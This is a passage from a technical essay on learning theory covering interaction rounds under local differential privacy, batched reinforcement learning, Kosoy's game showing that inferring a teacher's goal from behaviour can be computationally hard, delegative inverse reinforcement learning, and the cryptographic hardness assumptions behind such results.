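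The experiment has no outside environment. The agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chooses the next action. This counts as interaction in the formal sense because the agent's observations depend on its actions. A linear predictor forecasts the actions. The policy is a neural network that simulates ten steps ahead and adjusts itself towards actions that the predictor will forecast correctly if it keeps learning and incorrectly if it is frozen.

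Networks made only of linear layers kept their score up. Their actions resembled a wave whose pattern kept shifting, so a fixed linear rule could follow it only briefly. Making these networks deeper raised the score a lot, and making them wider raised it slightly. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear kind, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Lewandowski and colleagues warn that instability may explain part of the collapse, because although their networks had at most four layers, training through ten simulated steps is like training a network forty layers deep. They also speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity has the capacity to learn other, more useful behaviour, but they didn't test this. They have shown that it is possible to define an objective for which learning never ends, but their experiment doesn't test whether the tasks people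 care about resemble that objective.

### How many rounds a fixed environment needs

In many environments, a learner needs more than one round of questions, but only a limited number. If the environment does not change, the learner can stop once it knows enough, and several theorems give the number of rounds this takes.

Some of these theorems come from the study of private surveys. A server learns from the data of many people who don't trust it, so each person randomises an answer before sending it. Asked a yes-or-no question, a person might tell the truth three times in four and lie otherwise. One answer reveals little about that person, but the average over many thousands still shows how common "yes" is. The method satisfies local differential privacy with parameter $\epsilon$ if no answer is more than $e^\epsilon$ times as likely from one person's data as from another's. Here the ratio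 is three, so $\epsilon$ is about 1.1. In effect, the server can ask for approximate averages over the population but never sees an unrandomised example.

Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, built a task called masked parity in which this restriction makes a second round necessary. The secret is a string $r$ of $d$ bits and one extra bit $a$, the mask. Each input has a random string $x$, a position $i$ and a switch. The label is bit $i$ of $r$ when the switch is on. When the switch is off, the label records whether $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the positions where $r$ has a 1, and the mask flips that label if $a = 1$.

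In the first round the server asks $d$ questions at once. For each position $j$, it asks what share of all examples have the switch on, position $j$, and a label indicating that the secret bit is 1. The true share is $1/(2d)$ if bit $j$ of the secret $r$ is 1, and zero if it isn't. With $d = 128$, the server has to distinguish a share of 1/256 from zero, which is feasible with enough people. Once it has $r$, it asks in the second round what share of all examples have the switch off and a label that disagrees with the parity for $r$. That share is one half if the mask is on and zero if it is off, so one question is enough to determine whether the mask is on.

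A server with only one round can still find $r$, but it has to write its question about the mask before it knows $r$. There are $2^{128}$ versions of that question. Every version built on a wrong string gets the same answer whether the mask is on or off, because the labels match a wrong parity exactly half the time. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that a one-round learner with $t$ questions of reasonable precision gets at least a quarter of all inputs wrong with probability at least

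$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2^{d/3+2}}.$$

For $d = 128$ and a million questions, this is within one ten-millionth of one half, about what the learner would get by guessing the mask. Unlimited computing power doesn't help. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that the number of people needed is polynomial in $d$ with two rounds but exponential in $d$ with one.

The failure is mild, though, because a one-round learner can always score 75 per cent by getting the switched-on half right and guessing on the rest. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues point out that no such task could keep a one-round learner near chance when the distribution of inputs is known, because if a learner can beat chance by a useful margin with several rounds of averages, some learner can also do so with a single round. The extra round also matters only because of the privacy rule. Without that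 rule, a learner that knew $r$ could compute the mask from a single clean example with the switch off.

#### An ordinary task that needs many rounds

Masked parity is an artificial problem, but *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints* (Dagan and Feldman, 2019) proved a similar result for learning linear classifiers, one of the most common tasks in machine learning. A linear classifier, such as a simple spam filter, gives each feature a weight and decides by the sign of the weighted sum. It has margin $\gamma$ if every example, scaled to length one, lies at least $\gamma$ from the boundary between the two classes.

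With many rounds this is easy. The server starts with some weights, requests the average of the examples that those weights misclassify, uses it to adjust the weights, and repeats. Each request therefore depends on all earlier answers. About $1/\gamma^2$ rounds are enough, or on the order of 10,000 for a margin of 0.01, and the number of people required grows only polynomially. With one round, an efficient method can beat chance by an amount proportional to $\gamma$, or roughly one percentage point for the same margin. The number of people needed to do substantially better grows exponentially as the margin shrinks. The one-round learner can end up much closer to chance here than in masked parity because the server isn't given the distribution of inputs.

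The exponential growth sets in slowly. The number of people in the proved bound is $e$ raised to a constant times $(1/\gamma)^a$, where the exponent $a$ is below 2/5. For a margin of $\gamma = 0.01$, even $(1/\gamma)^{2/5}$ is only about six. The theorem therefore rules out a general one-round method for arbitrarily small margins, but it does not show that a survey of realistic size would fail.

The same kind of bound applies without a privacy requirement if each person can send only a few bits. It also covers fitting linear models by minimising a convex loss, the bowl-shaped measure of error used in much of applied statistics. Ordinary least-squares regression is an exception that works in one round, because it needs only simple averages and pairwise products. If the server has a public collection of unlabelled examples, it can also learn large-margin classifiers efficiently in one round,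 so passive data can replace interaction in this case. The bound matters in practice because the private systems that companies had deployed by then used a single round to avoid network delays. Dagan and Feldman left open whether a handful of rounds would be enough, since the known methods take a number that grows polynomially and their proof rules out only one.

Besides the number of rounds, it matters whether a server questions each person only once, using the answers to choose what it asks the next person, or returns to the same people repeatedly. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* proves that for some problems, returning to the same people exponentially reduces the number of people needed, though Dagan and Feldman call the known problems of this sort rather unnatural.

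#### Rounds in reinforcement learning

If an agent has to act in its environment and can't query arbitrary parts of it, the number of rounds it needs depends on the length of the task. A round is a batch of episodes whose policies the agent must choose before it sees any of the results. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, review the theory of this case, which arises wherever changing policies is difficult, as in a hospital that has to test a new treatment policy and get ethical approval for it.

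The standard measure is regret, the total reward lost over $T$ episodes compared with always following the best policy. An agent that never improves has regret proportional to $T$, and the best algorithms reduce it to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. In an environment with a modest number of states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$, an agent needs at least on the order of $H/\log T$ batches to do better than regret proportional to $T$. The example of the two doors with keypads suggests why. The agent can't collect useful data on the inner door until an earlier batch has shown how to get through the outer one. The bound is divided by $\log T$ because in a large enough batch some episodes will get through several steps by random choices alone.

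Regret near $\sqrt{T}$ requires slightly more batches, on the order of $H/\log T + \log\log T$. The second term grows very slowly. With base-two logarithms, it is about four for a million episodes and about five for a trillion. Yin and colleagues describe an algorithm that comes close to this limit, using on the order of $H + \log\log T$ batches. After each stage, it estimates the value of every remaining policy and drops those that are clearly worse than the best.

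The stages get longer as the surviving policies get better. In a run of a million episodes, the first four stages last about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 episodes, and a fifth takes the remainder. In the first stage the agent may lose all the reward, up to 1,000 episodes' worth. Those episodes let it estimate each policy's value to within about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 3 per cent, ignoring factors for the size of the problem. It therefore loses about 3 per cent of the reward in each of the next 32,000 episodes, which again adds up to about 1,000 episodes' worth. The loss is roughly the same in every later stage, so the total over five stages stays within a small multiple of $\sqrt{T}$.

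If the reward lost during exploration doesn't matter, the agent can explore one step of the task at a time, using what it has learned about the earlier steps to reach the next. It then needs $2H$ rounds, and the data it collects are enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward chosen afterwards. If the environment is described by a linear model instead of a table of states, $H$ batches are enough to do the same.

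These figures count batches and episodes, not computing time. An environment with ten states, two actions and ten steps has $2^{100}$ policies that assign one action to each state at each step, so an algorithm that has to compare every policy it hasn't ruled out is impractical unless it finds a shortcut. Yin and colleagues report that algorithms with few batches are mostly inefficient for this reason, even in small environments. They also say it is an open problem whether an agent with a linear model can reach regret near $\sqrt{T}$ in so few batches, since the best methods they know of need a number of batches that grows with $\log T$.

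## Watching a teacher whose aim cannot be read from its behaviour

In the tasks so far, the learner knew what counted as success because its data had labels or its actions earned a known reward. A learner that takes over a task from someone else may not know this. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner tries to infer a goal from the behaviour of someone who already pursues it well. For example, a household robot might watch its owner tidy the kitchen to work out what she cares about, since few people could write all of that down.

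The familiar difficulty is statistical, because many goals can explain the same demonstrations. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, calls the problem "fundamentally ill-posed" for this reason. Someone who cycles to work may want the exercise or may want to save the fare, and watching them cycle for more days won't show which. *IRL is hard*, by the AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, constructs a game in which the difficulty is computational. The demonstrations determine the goal, and the learner is missing only one bit, but it can't feasibly compute that bit from what it sees.

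### The game

A Student watches a Teacher play a game for many episodes and then takes the Teacher's place. The Student knows the rules, but it doesn't know the bit $\alpha$ that determines the Teacher's goal, and it initially considers both values equally likely. A Gamemaster runs the game and knows $\alpha$. An Adversary gains whatever the Teacher loses.

The game uses public-key encryption and parities. For $n$-bit strings $t$ and $x$, the parity $t \cdot x$ is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the positions where $t$ has a 1, and 0 otherwise. An episode goes as follows.

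1. The Gamemaster creates two pairs of keys and posts the public ones, $b_1$ and $b_2$.
2. The Adversary privately sends the Gamemaster a string $s$ of $2n$ bits, a bit $g$ and a number $h$, which is 1 or 2. These are bets on what the Teacher will do.
3. The Teacher posts two $n$-bit messages, $y_1$ and $y_2$. If it plays well, it picks two random strings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and posts their encryptions under $b_1$ and $b_2$.
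4. The Gamemaster decrypts both messages and flips a coin $\beta$. If $\beta = 0$, it picks random strings $t_1$ and $t_2$ for which both parities, $t_1 \cdot x_1$ and $t_2 \cdot x_2$, equal $1 - \alpha$. If $\beta = 1$, it picks them so that the two parities differ. It posts $t_1$ and $t_2$.
5. The Teacher chooses $i$, either 1 or 2, and posts it together with a string $x$. A Teacher that plays well posts $x_i$, which opens one of its two encrypted messages.
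6. The Gamemaster publishes the Adversary's $s$, $g$ and $h$.

The Student sees every public message, but not the private keys, the coin or the reward. Write $e(x, b)$ for the encryption of $x$ under key $b$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The Teacher's reward is $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$, where

$$r_1 = \mathbf{1}[e(x, b_i) = y_i]\,\bigl(1 + \mathbf{1}[t_i \cdot x = \alpha]\bigr),$$

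$$r_2 = -\,\mathbf{1}[s \cdot y_1 y_2 = g], \qquad r_3 = -\,\mathbf{1}[t_i \cdot x \neq \alpha]\;\mathbf{1}[i = h].$$

The first term gives the Teacher one point for opening a message honestly and a second if the parity of the opened string equals $\alpha$. Its best strategy is to open the string whose parity is $\alpha$ when there is one. That earns two points when $\beta = 1$ and one when $\beta = 0$, for an average of 3/2.

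The Teacher loses points under the other two terms if it is predictable. In $r_2$, the Adversary bets on a parity of the bits in the Teacher's two posted messages, joined end to end, and the Teacher loses a point if the bet is right. In $r_3$, the Teacher loses a point if it opens a string with the unwanted parity and the Adversary guessed which of the two it would open. A Teacher that picks its strings at random, and opens one at random when both have the unwanted parity, loses an average of 1/2 under $r_2$ and 1/4 under $r_3$, which leaves it with 3/4 per episode. Any bias in its choices would let the Adversary guess right more often. The Teacher's best strategy is therefore unique, up to differences that no feasible computation can detect.

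### Why the record does not help

When the Teacher plays this way, there are four possible cases.

| Goal $\alpha$ | Coin $\beta$ | Parity of the string the Teacher opens | Parity of the string it leaves encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Student can compute only the third column, which is a fair coin flip whichever goal the Teacher has. If the Student scores the whole record assuming the goal is 0, and then again assuming it is 1, it gets an average of 3/4 per episode both times, so the Teacher looks equally good at pursuing either goal. Copying the Teacher's choices doesn't help either, because the Teacher opens strings of each parity equally often.

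The last column, however, is always the opposite of $\alpha$, so reading the unopened message would reveal the goal. The Student has that message only in encrypted form, so the barrier is computational. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that anyone who can predict such a parity noticeably better than chance, given only the encrypted string and $t$, can also recover the string. Further episodes don't help, because each one uses new keys and new strings.

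Kosoy shows that, if public-key encryption is possible, a polynomial-time Student that has watched any polynomial number $q(n)$ of episodes does not do significantly better than a "Lazy Student" that ignores the Teacher and acts on its prior beliefs. The Teacher and the Gamemaster also need only polynomial time. In its first episode in charge, a Lazy Student opens the wanted string only by luck. If the Adversary bets at random, it averages 3/8 of a point, half of what the Teacher gets.

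### Which kinds of interaction would help

If the Student saw the reward even once, it could tell which parity is wanted. It can work out $r_2$ from the public messages and subtract it from the reward. A remainder below 2 means the opened string had the unwanted parity.

The Student could also learn the goal by playing, even without seeing the reward. A Student in the Teacher's place picks both strings itself, so it knows both parities. Half the time they are equal, and their common value is then $1 - \alpha$, so the Student learns the goal after two episodes on average. This doesn't contradict Kosoy's result, because a Lazy Student can learn the same way once it has taken over.

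It does suggest that Student and Teacher should take turns. But if the Gamemaster knows who is in control, it can set $\beta = 1$ whenever the Student plays. The two parities then always differ, so the Student sees one 0 and one 1 and learns nothing about which the Teacher wants. However many turns it takes, the Student can only guess, which earns it 3/4 per episode under this rule, while a player who knew the goal would earn 3/2.

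If the Student and the Teacher can swap places without the Gamemaster noticing, the Gamemaster has to treat them alike, so it can't hide the goal both from a Student who plays and from one who watches. If it sets $\beta$ by flipping a fair coin, the Student learns $\alpha$ by playing. If it always sets $\beta = 1$, the Student learns $\alpha$ by watching, because the Teacher opens a string of parity $\alpha$ every time. If the coin is biased either way, the Student can still learn $\alpha$ by watching, but learns more slowly as the bias shrinks.

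Kosoy expected hidden swaps to work far beyond this game. In her sketch, the Student switches at random between four modes: acting as a Teacher whose goal is 0, acting as a Teacher whose goal is 1, handing control to the real Teacher, and playing as well as it can with what it knows so far. The environment can't anticipate the switches, so differences in how it responds are evidence about the goal. She thought some polynomial-time Student of this kind would probably do well in arbitrary environments, and could even outperform the Teacher in the fourth mode. She suggested that the swap might stay roughly hidden on a Twitter account that either the human or the AI controls. She gave no proof, and conceded that no real setting can be completely isolated from the switch between human and AI.

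The Student could also run the game in the Gamemaster's place. If it made the keys, it could decrypt both of the Teacher's messages, choose $t_1$ and $t_2$ so that the parities differed, and see which string the Teacher opened. One episode would be enough, provided the Teacher cared about the reward as much as before. The Teacher's behaviour is uninformative only in the situations that this Gamemaster sets up.

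An agent can sometimes learn the goal from the human's reaction to its actions. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that acts for a human in a series of tasks. Each time the agent surprises the human by acting suboptimally, the human demonstrates what it should have done. In Kosoy's game, this demonstration would be as uninformative as all the others, but the agent could learn the goal from the human's surprise, as long as the human could tell a bad choice from an episode in which both strings had the unwanted parity.

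### What Kosoy proved later

Kosoy developed the idea of swapping control in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At any step, the agent can let an advisor choose the action. The advisor knows the environment and the reward, but the agent knows neither. An action has the same effect whoever chooses it. The agent starts with a countable list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Kosoy proved that, under certain assumptions about the advisor, such an agent gets nearly all the value available as its planning horizon grows.

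A reader worked out in the comments how good the advisor has to be. Let $t$ be the number of steps the agent plans for, and suppose that each choice the advisor makes costs about $1/\rho$ of the total value, so that a more rational advisor has a larger $\rho$. The agent acts alone when it expects this to cost less than $t^{-1/x}/\rho$, for some number $x$, and otherwise asks. Acting alone for about $t$ steps then costs at most about $t^{1-1/x}/\rho$. The agent asks at most about $t^{2/x}$ times, which costs $t^{2/x}/\rho$. The exponents are equal at $x = 3$, so the total loss is about

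$$\frac{t^{2/3}}{\rho},$$

and it vanishes only if $\rho$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the agent asks up to 10,000 times, and a typical choice by the advisor has to cost much less than one ten-thousandth of everything at stake. An advisor that merely favours better actions over worse ones can meet this condition. The theorem also allows for states in which the advisor has been corrupted and its choices no longer mean anything, but the advisor then has to be extremely averse to entering them. Kosoy herself calls the assumption about the advisor "unrealistically strong".

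The theorem doesn't prove her conjecture about hidden swaps, because it doesn't account for computing time. An agent with unlimited computing power could learn $\alpha$ in the original game by breaking the encryption, without any swap. The theorem addresses a statistical problem that the game doesn't have. Some mistakes can't be undone, so the agent has to rely on the advisor when trying an action would be too risky.

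Her next results are further from the Student's problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* drops the requirement that the advisor's most likely action be the best one, but lets the agent see the reward. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a bound on regret for an agent that has one long run, with no fresh episodes, in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. The bound is useful for safe exploration, but in her original game an agent that could see the reward would not need to ask anything.

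*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of this research, lists inferring goals from behaviour as an open problem, even ignoring limits on computing time. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone can't determine a goal, since any agent can be described as wanting to do exactly what it does. Kosoy disagrees. She proposes looking for a goal that the agent's policy serves well and that takes fewer bits to describe than the policy itself, which rules out the trivial goal of doing whatever the agent does. She conjectured that this would determine an ideal agent's goal almost uniquely, but later added a note that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might hold.

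The same overview assumes that the learner knows the other agent's complete policy, including what that agent would do in situations that never came up. A Student with a working copy of the Teacher could in effect question it, by running the copy against a Gamemaster of its own, and learn $\alpha$ in one simulated episode.

### The argument over what the game shows

Some readers of *IRL is hard* objected that the game is unfair, and one wanted the Adversary removed because a hostile environment can obviously prevent learning. Kosoy replied that this isn't obvious, since many learning algorithms cope with hostile environments by randomising, and that a first-time reader could ignore the Adversary and look only at $r_1$. She is right that the Adversary can be ignored, because it only stops the Teacher from revealing its goal through arbitrary choices. A Teacher that made those choices by coin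 flip would hide its goal just as well without an Adversary.

The objection has more force against the Gamemaster, which knows $\alpha$ and uses it to cancel out the Teacher's preference. If it gave both strings the same random parity when $\beta = 0$, instead of the unwanted one, the Teacher would open a string of parity $\alpha$ three times in four, and a few dozen episodes would reveal the goal. Kitchens don't change in ways that hide their owners' goals, but other agents might act to hide them. Kosoy challenged her critics to define a natural class of environments that excludes her game but still allows other agents about as complex as the learner, and none of them did.

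The same reader pointed out that the Teacher could signal its goal. The Student asks the Teacher to use one episode to reveal its goal through its choice of $i$, say 1 for a goal of 0 and 2 for a goal of 1. The Teacher would lose at most 3/4 of a point, even if the Adversary knew the plan. Kosoy had already granted in the post that a patient Teacher would accept such a loss. Her doubt was about human teachers, who would have to watch the machine and adapt their signals to it. She thought this was too much to ask of a fallible operator when a lot depends on the outcome. She also argued that people can't state their preferences formally, and so can't transmit them, which is why she wanted a machine to learn from behaviour. That is a fair reply for human values in general, but in the game the Teacher's preference is one bit, which is easy to send.

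Another commenter held that computational complexity stops people in practice only when somebody designs the obstacle, as in cryptography. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is infeasible in the worst case as far as anyone knows, yet engineers solve large instances every day. Kosoy strongly disagreed, writing that a box that solved every instance quickly would automate most engineering design and mathematical proof, and solve protein folding, so complexity must be holding people back all the time. On protein folding, later evidence supports the commenter, because DeepMind's AlphaFold went on to predict many protein structures with near-experimental accuracy although nobody has such a box. Kosoy's other reply is harder to dismiss. Approximate answers are often good enough for routing lorries, but an approximately correct goal may not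 be good enough if small errors about what people value can lead to disaster.

The last objection was that results of this kind always need an environment that is adversarial to one particular agent. Kosoy answered that the first counterexample found tends to be the most adversarial one, because it is the easiest to prove, and that in AI safety the burden of proof falls on those who say the bad cases are exceptional. Nobody in the exchange had a theorem about typical environments, but Kosoy guessed that in such an environment a learner that only watches would pick up some of the important information about the goal and miss the rest.

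## The hardness assumptions behind the results

The computational barriers described so far rest on unproved assumptions of different strengths. The weakest is that P differs from NP. A stronger one is that one-way functions exist, and an even stronger one is that public-key encryption is possible. Each implies the weaker ones, and nobody knows whether any of the reverse implications hold. The assumption that noisy parities are hard to learn concerns one specific problem and fits only partly into this order.

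### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

Roughly, NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P contains those it can also solve in polynomial time. Filling in a very large sudoku grid is in NP, because checking a finished grid is quick. If P equals NP, one-way functions can't exist. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explains that finding an input $x$ that gives a known output of a function $f$ is a problem in NP, because a computer can check a proposed $x$ by computing $f(x)$ and comparing it with that output.

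P ≠ NP means only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, and those inputs could be so rare that they never come up in practice. A learning result needs fast algorithms to fail on typical inputs. For example, the owner who sets door codes with a randomly drawn key needs that particular key to be safe, even if a thief would have struggled with some other key.

The environment also has to label its examples, so its builder needs hard problems with known answers. A one-way function $f$ supplies them. The builder picks a random $x$, computes $y = f(x)$, and asks for an input that produces $y$.

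If P ≠ NP, some learning problems are hard. One is finding a small circuit that reproduces a given set of labels, which is as hard as any problem in NP if an adversary can choose the inputs. But a learner only has to predict well, and may use a large circuit. The inputs in most learning problems are also random. In a discussion below the online essay *The subset parity learning problem*, its author suggested that the hardness of learning in this setting is probably closer to the existence of one-way functions than to P ≠ NP.

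### From a one-way function to a pseudorandom function

A one-way function can be a poor source of randomness, because its output may reveal half of its input as long as the other half is hard to recover. Turning it into a pseudorandom function takes two steps, the first of which is to extract bits that no efficient algorithm can predict.

Goldreich and Levin proved that if $f$ is a one-way function, someone who sees $f(x)$ and a random string $t$ can't feasibly predict the parity $t \cdot x$ noticeably better than chance. If $f$ also maps the $n$-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves, then $f(x)$, $t$ and $t \cdot x$ together make $2n+1$ bits that look random, although only $2n$ random bits went in. Applying the same step to $f(x)$ gives another bit, and continuing this way makes a pseudorandom generator. Other one-way functions can spread their outputs unevenly, and the general construction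 by Håstad and his colleagues has to correct for this.

The second step, due to Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, arranges copies of the generator in a tree. Let $G$ stretch $n$ bits to $2n$, and call the two halves of its output $G_0(s)$ and $G_1(s)$. The function with key $s$ uses each bit of the input to choose a half:

$$F_s(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) = G_{x_n}(\dots G_{x_2}(G_{x_1}(s)) \dots).$$

On the input 101, for example, the computation takes the right half of $G(s)$, runs $G$ on it and takes the left half, then runs $G$ on that and takes the right half. The first bit of the result can serve as the label. With 128-bit inputs, the tree has $2^{128}$ leaves, but reaching any one takes only 128 runs of $G$.

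We can show that the labels look random by replacing the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time from the top. After 128 replacements, the labels are coin flips. A learner that could tell the coin flips from the original labels would have to behave differently before and after at least one replacement. Each replacement only swaps outputs of the generator for random strings, and a thousand examples involve at most a thousand strings on each level. Such a learner would therefore give a feasible test that distinguishes the generator's output from true randomness, and we assume that no such test exists.

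### What public-key encryption adds

One-way functions are enough for ordinary encryption, in which two people who already share a secret key send each other private messages. Public-key encryption lets people who share no key do this over a channel that everyone can read. If public-key encryption exists, then so do one-way functions, because the process that turns random bits into a public key must be hard to invert. Otherwise anyone could recover the random bits and compute the private key.

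Kosoy's game uses the stronger assumption because the Teacher has to send the Gamemaster messages that the Student can't read, although the Teacher and Gamemaster share no secret beforehand. The same reason applies to the agent that probes a changing bit and has to keep the replies private. Kearns and Valiant's result on automata also relies on public keys.

The existence of secure public-key encryption is less certain than that of one-way functions. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo called it "fragile at best". All the systems then believed secure depended on a few problems in number theory, such as factoring, and Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer could solve them. Cryptographers have since built public-key systems on other problems, including versions of the problem described next.

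### Parities with noise

In the noisy-parity problem, a passive learner has to find an $n$-bit secret $s$ from labeled random inputs. The environment labels each input $x$ with $s \cdot x$ but flips the label with a fixed probability, here one in ten. The problem is easy for a learner that can make queries.

If the four-bit secret is 1101, the correct label for an input is 1 when its first, second and fourth bits contain an odd number of 1s. The learner gets four examples, and the environment has flipped the third label.

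| Input | Correct label | Label the learner sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | 1 |
| 0011 | 1 | 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | 0 |

With the correct labels, the learner could work out the secret directly. The first example shows that the first bit is 1. The inputs 0110 and 0111 differ only in the last position and have different labels, so the fourth bit is 1. The learner could then use the third example to find that the third bit is 0, and the second example to find that the second bit is 1.

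The same reasoning applied to the labels the learner sees gives 1011. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the single wrong label leaves the learner with a rule that does no better than chance.

With enough examples, the learner could find the secret by testing every candidate, since the true one fits about 90 per cent of the labels and the others about half. That is easy with sixteen candidates but not with $2^{1000}$. The learner could also pick $n$ examples at random and solve for the secret, which works if all their labels are correct. With 128 bits, this happens about once in 700,000 attempts, which a computer could manage. With 1,000 bits, it happens less than once in $10^{45}$. Faster methods are known, but none runs in polynomial time. A few thousand examples would almost certainly determine a 1,000-bit secret, so the difficulty is computational.

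If noisy parities are hard to learn, one-way functions exist, because computing the labels from the inputs, the secret and the list of flips is easy, but inverting that computation would reveal the secret. One-way functions might exist even if noisy parities are easy to learn. Michael Alekhnovich built public-key encryption from noisy parities in 2003, but he needed the noise rate to shrink as the inputs get longer. Nobody has done this at a constant noise rate, such as one in ten, without assuming that the problem takes much longer than polynomial time to solve. Some hardness results in reinforcement learning also assume that noisy parities are hard to learn.

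#### A barrier for gradient training

Neural networks trained by gradient descent fail to learn parities even without noise. *The subset parity learning problem* explains that a student of algebra can find the right subset from about $2n$ clean examples in roughly $n^3$ steps. Gradient descent instead repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to reduce its average error on a batch of examples. A candidate subset that is wrong in one position fits no better than one that is wrong in fifty, so training has no partial success to build on. The adjustment towards the right subset is exponentially small, much smaller than the random variation between batches.

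This barrier needs no unproved assumption, and it holds for methods that use only noisy averages over examples. The essay overstates it by applying it to every architecture and batch size. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that a network trained on one example at a time, with precise enough arithmetic, can be built to imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including the algebraic one.

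### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what people can currently prove. He illustrated them with the story of the schoolboy Gauss instantly adding up the numbers from 1 to 100. In his version, Gauss's teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show the class.

In Algorithmica, a hypothetical world where P equals NP, any problem whose answer can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. This makes learning from examples easy. Given enough sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, a computer could find the simplest program that reproduces the marks. It would learn English grammar this way if people use a reasonably simple procedure to judge sentences.

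Hard problems exist in Heuristica, but they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day.

In Pessiland, hard problems are easy to generate, but one-way functions don't exist. Grouse can give Gauss problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Typical hardness alone therefore doesn't produce a learning barrier, because an environment could generate hard questions, but not together with the answers it needs for labels.

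Minicrypt has one-way functions, so Grouse can set Gauss a hard problem and know the answer himself, but it has no public-key encryption. Cryptomania has both. There, Grouse and a favourite pupil can agree on a problem by talking aloud in class, and both will know the answer, but Gauss will not, even though he heard everything. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world.

| World | Random examples, with labels from a pseudorandom function | Watching the Teacher in Kosoy's game |
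|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Learner succeeds | Student learns the goal |
| Heuristica | Learner succeeds | Student learns the goal |
| Pessiland | Learner succeeds | Student learns the goal |
| Minicrypt | Learner stays at chance | Student learns the goal |
| Cryptomania | Learner stays at chance | Student can only guess |

The entries for the first three worlds hold for nearly all keys but may fail for some. If noisy parities are hard to learn, we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

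### Learning to impersonate someone

The first three worlds have no one-way functions, and a learner in them can do much more than break these particular constructions. Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate* (2006) studies an eavesdropper, Eve, who learns passively by watching Alice and Bob talk. Alice and Bob share a secret that lets Alice recognise Bob. Eve wants to interact with Alice and pass as Bob without knowing the secret.

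In Naor and Rothblum's model, a program $G$ draws the initial secret, and Bob runs a program $D$. In each round, $D$ takes the public record, Bob's private memory and fresh coin flips, and produces a message and an updated memory. Bob's behaviour can therefore change in any way as the conversation goes on, and they call the result an adaptively changing distribution. Eve knows both programs but sees only the messages. She chooses when to stop watching and predict the probabilities of Bob's next message.

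Eve succeeds if her prediction is within $\epsilon$ of what someone with the initial secret and the public record would predict, and she may fail with probability at most $\delta$. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any event. The comparison uses Alice's knowledge rather than Bob's because Bob may already have privately flipped the coin that determines his next message. Eve doesn't need to predict the result of that flip, since Alice couldn't predict it either.

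#### With unlimited computing power

Suppose that in each round Alice sends a random number and Bob replies with one bit of a pseudorandom function under their shared 128-bit key. If Eve has unlimited computing power, she can almost certainly work out the key from about 140 replies, just as the key to the estate of flats could be worked out from a thousand door codes.

Revealing less doesn't protect Bob. In each round, Eve works out how likely each possible secret is, given the messages so far. If nearly all the likely secrets would lead Bob to send nearly the same next message, she can pick one of them and impersonate him without knowing which is right. If they would lead to different messages, she learns something about the secret from the one he sends.

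Naor and Rothblum proved that whenever Eve has to keep watching, her uncertainty about the secret, measured in bits of entropy, falls on average by at least $\epsilon^2\delta/32$. With $|S|$ possible secrets it starts at no more than $\log_2 |S|$, so she needs at most

$$\frac{64 \log_2 |S|}{\delta^2 \epsilon^2}$$

rounds. For a 128-bit secret with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is about 82 million, which is large but nothing like the $2^{128}$ possible secrets. The true number may be much smaller. They also proved that against some Bobs, Eve needs on the order of $1/\delta + \log_2|S|/\epsilon$ rounds, or roughly a thousand in this example if one ignores constants.

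Watching is therefore enough, statistically, to learn to play Bob's part. But the guarantee covers only his next message in a conversation that the real Bob has conducted up to that point, and it doesn't cover questions Alice never asks.

#### With feasible computing power

If one-way functions exist, an efficient Eve can fail against a simple Bob. He uses the shared secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator and sends the next $n$ bits of its output in each round. Alice can predict every message exactly, but they look like coin flips to Eve.

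Naor and Rothblum's main result is the converse, that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate any efficient Bob. The whole conversation is an easily computed function of the random bits that $G$ and $D$ used. Without one-way functions, Eve can invert it and find random bits that would have produced the messages she has seen. An earlier theorem by Impagliazzo and Michael Luby lets her draw these bits almost evenly from all the possibilities, so she doesn't keep getting the same unrepresentative one. She then runs Bob's program from there to get a plausible secret and next message.

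She also has to know when to stop, so she draws many plausible secrets and tests whether they lead to similar next messages. This test requires her to invert a second function built from the first, and it makes her learn more slowly than the unlimited Eve. The bound on the number of rounds contains $1/\epsilon^4$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, which is 100 times larger when $\epsilon = 0.1$.

### Learning without knowing the program

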